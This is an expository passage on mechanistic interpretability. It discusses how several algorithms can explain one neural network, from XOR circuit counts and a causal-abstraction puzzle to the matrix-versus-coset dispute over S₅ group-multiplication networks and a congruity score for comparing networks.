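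P1 and P2 give the same answer to every input, so testing predictions on new inputs cannot show which one N4 implements. But Geiger, Harding and Icard also want explanations to cover how a system changes as it learns and adapts, and the two algorithms differ in this respect. If an engineer shrinks N4 by deleting neurons that don't affect its answers, the idle neuron will be deleted first. Every intervention based on P1 still works afterward, while those based on P2 fail in at least 86.7% of cases.

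## When several algorithms fit the same network

P2 passed the intervention test on N4 because the alignment map supplied a connection that the network lacked. Several descriptions can also pass without such an error, and it then matters whether they conflict or only differ in detail. Suppose N1 had another hidden layer that copied the first, so that both held (a + b, c). One researcher locates s in the first layer and another locates it in the second. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 9), swapping s in either layer gives 12. Both researchers are right, because they describe two stages of the same computation. If one claimed that the network first adds a and b, and the other that it first adds b and c, they would disagree about how it works.

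### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues ask whether the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation of a network. They trained very small networks so that they could list a large share of the candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

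One common strategy starts with a *circuit*, a part of the network that still gives the right answers on its own. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits and interpreted each one by assigning its neurons logic gates that fit their activations. A neuron can fit more than one gate. For example, a neuron that computes a + b takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It is an OR gate if 1 and 2 both count as true, and an AND gate if only 2 does. An interpretation was valid only if every later neuron also worked as a gate on the earlier ones. Even so, the circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, or about 536 each on average.

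The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that pass interchange interventions. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both", which needs an OR and an AND, or as "a without b, or b without a", which needs two different intermediate values. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas for XOR within the depth their network allowed, and tested two. Both reached an IIA of 100%, with 159 alignments in total across the two.

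As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm strategy. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training one network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because less of the network was free for alternatives.

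These counts overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this definition, the two researchers who found s in successive layers have incompatible explanations. The result for the two XOR formulas is harder to dismiss, since both passed every swap. A stricter test might reject one of them, because IIA doesn't require an explanation to account for every part of the network, as the full theory of causal abstraction does. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring simpler explanations would settle the choice, since it didn't narrow the candidates to one in their experiments.

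The evidence from language models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits with different components had the same function in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) the alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in three model families. Alternatives were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The paper also reports that setting neurons to zero led to completely different verdicts on the same neurons than replacing their values with values from other inputs.

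### An abstraction that names the wrong input

Two descriptions of a network can pass the same test and still conflict, as in this puzzle about causal abstraction. A network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. It copies x₁ to x₃ and x₃ to the answer. It also copies x₂ to x₄, which nothing uses. The only inputs considered are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The proposed algorithm is a chain of three variables, in which y₂ copies y₁ and y₃ copies y₂. A researcher correctly aligns y₂ with x₃ and y₃ with the answer, but wrongly aligns y₁ with x₂.

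| Case | x₁ | x₂ = y₁ | x₃ = y₂ | Network's answer | Algorithm's y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input (0, 0), middle variable set to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input (1, 1), middle variable set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network and the algorithm agree in every row, so the abstraction is valid for these inputs. However, the abstraction implies that x₂ causes the answer. On the input (1, 0), which is not one of the rows, the network answers 1, but the algorithm reads x₂ and predicts 0.

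The correct alignment, with y₁ as x₁, passes the same four checks. The wrong alignment predicts reliably if it is restricted to inputs where x₁ = x₂, but it still misidentifies the cause, and anyone who tried to control the answer by changing x₂ alone would fail. An extra intervention distinguishes the two alignments, because setting x₁ to 1 on the input (0, 0) changes the answer and setting x₂ to 1 does not. The original test did not reveal this difference because it intervened only on the middle variable and never gave the two inputs different values. In a language model, many features of the text occur together, and a researcher may not know which ones to vary separately.

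### Matrices or cosets

A dispute about group multiplication shows how hard it can be to tell whether two accounts of a real network conflict. A *group* is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, subject to a few conditions. Addition modulo p is one example. Another is S₅, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects. Two permutations are combined by carrying out one after the other. A network that learns S₅ receives one of 14,400 pairs of permutations, a and b, and must output their combination, ab.

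Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve this task with matrices. A *representation* assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each permutation a, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining permutations. An *irreducible* representation is one that doesn't split into smaller ones. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
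2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Give each candidate answer c the logit tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)).

Here c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and tr is the *trace*, the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The trace is largest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos w(a + b − c), twice the clock's logit, so the clock algorithm is a special case.

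Chughtai and colleagues found two representations in their main network. The "sign" representation assigns 1 to permutations that take an even number of exchanges and −1 to the others, and the "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. The traces for these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the part of the hidden activations that corresponds to the standard matrix for ab, ρ(ab), raised the loss, a measure of error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the parts for a and b alone changed nothing. These interventions show that the network's performance depends on the information in ρ(ab), but not that the network multiplies matrices to get it.

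In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied networks of the same design but reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from the multiplication of signs. They concluded that the network uses *cosets*, which are sets such as the 24 permutations that move object 1 to place 5.

Addition is enough to check whether a combined permutation belongs to this coset. The first permutation moves object 1 to place k, and the second moves whatever is at place m to place 5, so the combination moves object 1 to place 5 exactly when k = m. In their example, Stander and colleagues give the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. A hidden neuron subtracts the value for k from the value for m, so the result is zero exactly when the places match. When the result is not zero, the network can favor the 96 answers outside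 the coset. ReLU also turns negative results into zero, so other neurons have to cover the cases that one neuron misses. The 25 combinations of object and place together identify the answer.

Stander and colleagues tested this account on 128 networks with interventions that changed the activations or the network itself.

| Change | Mean accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
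| Exchange the embeddings of a and b | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of both embeddings | 100% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reverse the sign of a's embedding only | 0% | 22.39 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |

The coset account fits all of these results, but the matrix account also predicts the effects of the sign changes. In the coset account, a total of zero stays zero if both signs change, but matching places no longer cancel if only one does. In the matrix account, reversing the signs of both matrices leaves their product unchanged, while reversing one reverses the product's sign, so the right answer gets the lowest logit. The last row is better evidence for cosets. The absolute value keeps the negative totals that ReLU discards, so each neuron separates zero from everything else. The matrix account doesn't specify how ReLU multiplies matrices, so it gives no reason to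 expect an improvement.

For the standard representation, the two accounts are closer than they seem. To illustrate, the combined permutation ab can be written as a 5 × 5 table with a 1 wherever it moves object i to place j, and 0 elsewhere. This table records membership in all 25 cosets, and it is also a matrix representation that splits into the standard representation and a constant. The trace for a candidate c equals the number of objects that ab and c move to the same place, minus 1. This is 4 for the right answer and at most 2 for any other. A network that counts shared cosets could therefore have exactly the same logits as one that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices. This correspondence does not hold in general. S₅ has 156 subgroups, each with its own cosets, but only seven irreducible representations, and Stander and colleagues point out that the cosets of most subgroups involve several representations.

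### A third account, with a proof of accuracy

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that explains both sets of observations. The matrices of the standard representation permute five evenly spaced vectors, just as the permutations move five objects. Each neuron uses the projections of these vectors onto one direction. The projections can be 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, because the vectors and the numbers both sum to zero. In the ideal circuit, all the neurons share one direction, and each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors has at least one neuron that covers it.

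Wu, Jaburi and colleagues prove that a neuron's response to one input has this form exactly when it fits both earlier descriptions, meaning that it comes from one irreducible representation and is constant on cosets. The earlier groups' observations about individual neurons were therefore compatible, but their claims about the algorithm were incomplete. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain the ReLU step, and Stander and colleagues did not explain why the network used particular numbers for the cosets or what determined its output weights.

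To test how much each account explains, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues turned it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy:

1. Build an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads every other answer in the ideal network.
3. Calculate a limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones.
4. Count an input as correct if the lead is larger than this limit.

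For example, if the right answer leads by 5 in the ideal network, and the real network's differences from it can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also answer correctly. A good explanation makes the program faster than running the network on every input. In the new account, the ideal network treats all input pairs alike, so the program has to run it only once.

The method was applied to 100 networks trained on S₅. Testing every input took 2.20 seconds on average, and the program based on the new account took 0.75 seconds. That program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and gave no guarantee for about half. Many of the failures had a clear cause, such as neurons that didn't share a direction. The program based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network.

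A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset account, because the result depends on how the informal explanation is translated into a program, and Wu, Jaburi and colleagues acknowledge that their translation may have been too pessimistic. The successful guarantees are strong evidence because the program has to bound every difference between the explanation and the real weights.

The interventions gave weaker support. When Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' experiments on a different network, one to which the coset account could not apply, they got results in the same direction. Passing these tests therefore doesn't show that a network uses the coset algorithm, although failing them would have been strong evidence that it doesn't.

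Later work has mostly moved on from choosing between the two older accounts. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu, Jaburi and colleagues with unifying them and analyzes how irreducible representations emerge during training. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies mathematically whether networks learn these representations for any finite group. A small test by a self-described newcomer, *how a network learns a finite group irreps vs cosets tested*, compares two 104-element groups whose representations have the same traces but whose subgroups differ. Cosets added no information beyond the representations the networks already used. But the test measured only what could be read from the activations, so it doesn't show how the networks computed their answers.

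### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

The dispute over S₅ began because each research team had to name an algorithm. Sun and Toneva ask only whether two networks run the same algorithm, without having to name it, and call this *interpretive equivalence*. Because one network can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can have many implementations, they compare whole sets of implementations. They define two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

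Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a score called *congruity*:

1. Make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behavior on the task.
2. Take two variants of the first network and one of the second. Score 1 if the first network's variants are at least as similar to each other as one of them is to the second network's variant, and 0 otherwise.
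3. Do the same with the networks exchanged.
4. Repeat these steps n times and add up all the scores to get s.

The result is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the networks run the same algorithm, a variant of one should be no closer to its sibling than to a variant of the other. Each comparison then scores 1 about half the time, so s/n is about 1 and congruity is close to 1. If the networks run clearly different algorithms, siblings are always closer, so s/n is 2 and congruity is 0. Suppose siblings are closer in 60 of 100 rounds for the first network and 70 of 100 for the second. Then s/n = (60 + 70)/100 = 1.3, and congruity is 0.7.

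Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn each network's hidden states into the other's. The variants are necessary because a direct comparison can rate two networks as identical even when they run different algorithms. For example, if N1 and N2 each had an idle neuron that stored b, their hidden states would be (a + b, c, b) and (a, b + c, b). A linear map could turn either one into the other exactly, although one network would still run P1 and the other P2. Changing the idle neuron doesn't affect the answers, so the procedure can produce variants in which it no longer stores b. For most of these, no exact linear map between the two networks exists.

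Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on their 600 networks with hand-written sorting and counting algorithms, for which the correct answer is known. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm and close to zero between sorting and counting. The four sorting algorithms are distinct but share an approach, and their average congruity of 0.43 suggests that the score can measure degrees of difference.

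Sun and Toneva then studied indirect object identification in language models. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the small and medium versions of GPT-2 and a different one across the Pythia models. Congruity matched this division, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could therefore study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply what they learn to one with 2.8 billion. They have no firm explanation for exceptions such as the higher congruity between the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and medium GPT-2.

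The result is encouraging, but models in one family also resemble each other in architecture and training, which could raise congruity even without a shared algorithm. The hand-written networks are better evidence because their architectures varied within each algorithm. The method also involves some prior interpretation, because Sun and Toneva used earlier studies to identify which components lay outside the circuit when they made variants of the language models.

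Their mathematical guarantees require each layer's representation to be approximately linearly related to the output, and small changes in the circuit to cause only proportionately small changes in the representation. The two networks must also have similar outputs, and the representations must retain the features that distinguish one implementation from another. Linear comparison may fail for representations that lie on complicated curved surfaces. It is also less informative when an algorithm is so vague that very different networks implement it.

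The score has a further weakness, which follows from the formula. Suppose one network's variants are tightly clustered, while the other's are widely scattered around them. Siblings could then be closer in every comparison for the first network and in none for the second. In that case s/n and congruity are both 1, although the two sets of variants are clearly different. Reporting the two counts separately would show the difference.

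### Choosing between descriptions

One response to multiple explanations is to accept them all. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but make the same predictions. On this pragmatic view, an explanation only has to help people predict or control a network. This view works well for the standard representation of S₅, where a table of cosets and a matrix contain the same information, and for descriptions that differ only in detail. But it works badly for the puzzle with two inputs, because different descriptions imply changing different inputs.

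More interventions can settle such conflicts if the candidate algorithms predict different results. Changing one input alone was enough in the puzzle. Reversing the signs of the embeddings did not settle the conflict in the group networks, because the coset and matrix algorithms both predicted the outcome. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that incompatible algorithms can all pass every interchange intervention if the alignment maps are unrestricted, so researchers also have to justify their choice of map.

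Another option is to prefer the account that explains facts it was not designed to fit. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S₅ and noticed that they learned the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size, which their own account did not explain. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues' account explains the difference by circuit size, since the smallest complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other. Ranking all the representations by the size of their smallest set of vectors also matches the order of how often networks learned them. These frequencies were already public, so explaining them is weaker evidence than a successful prediction for an untested group.
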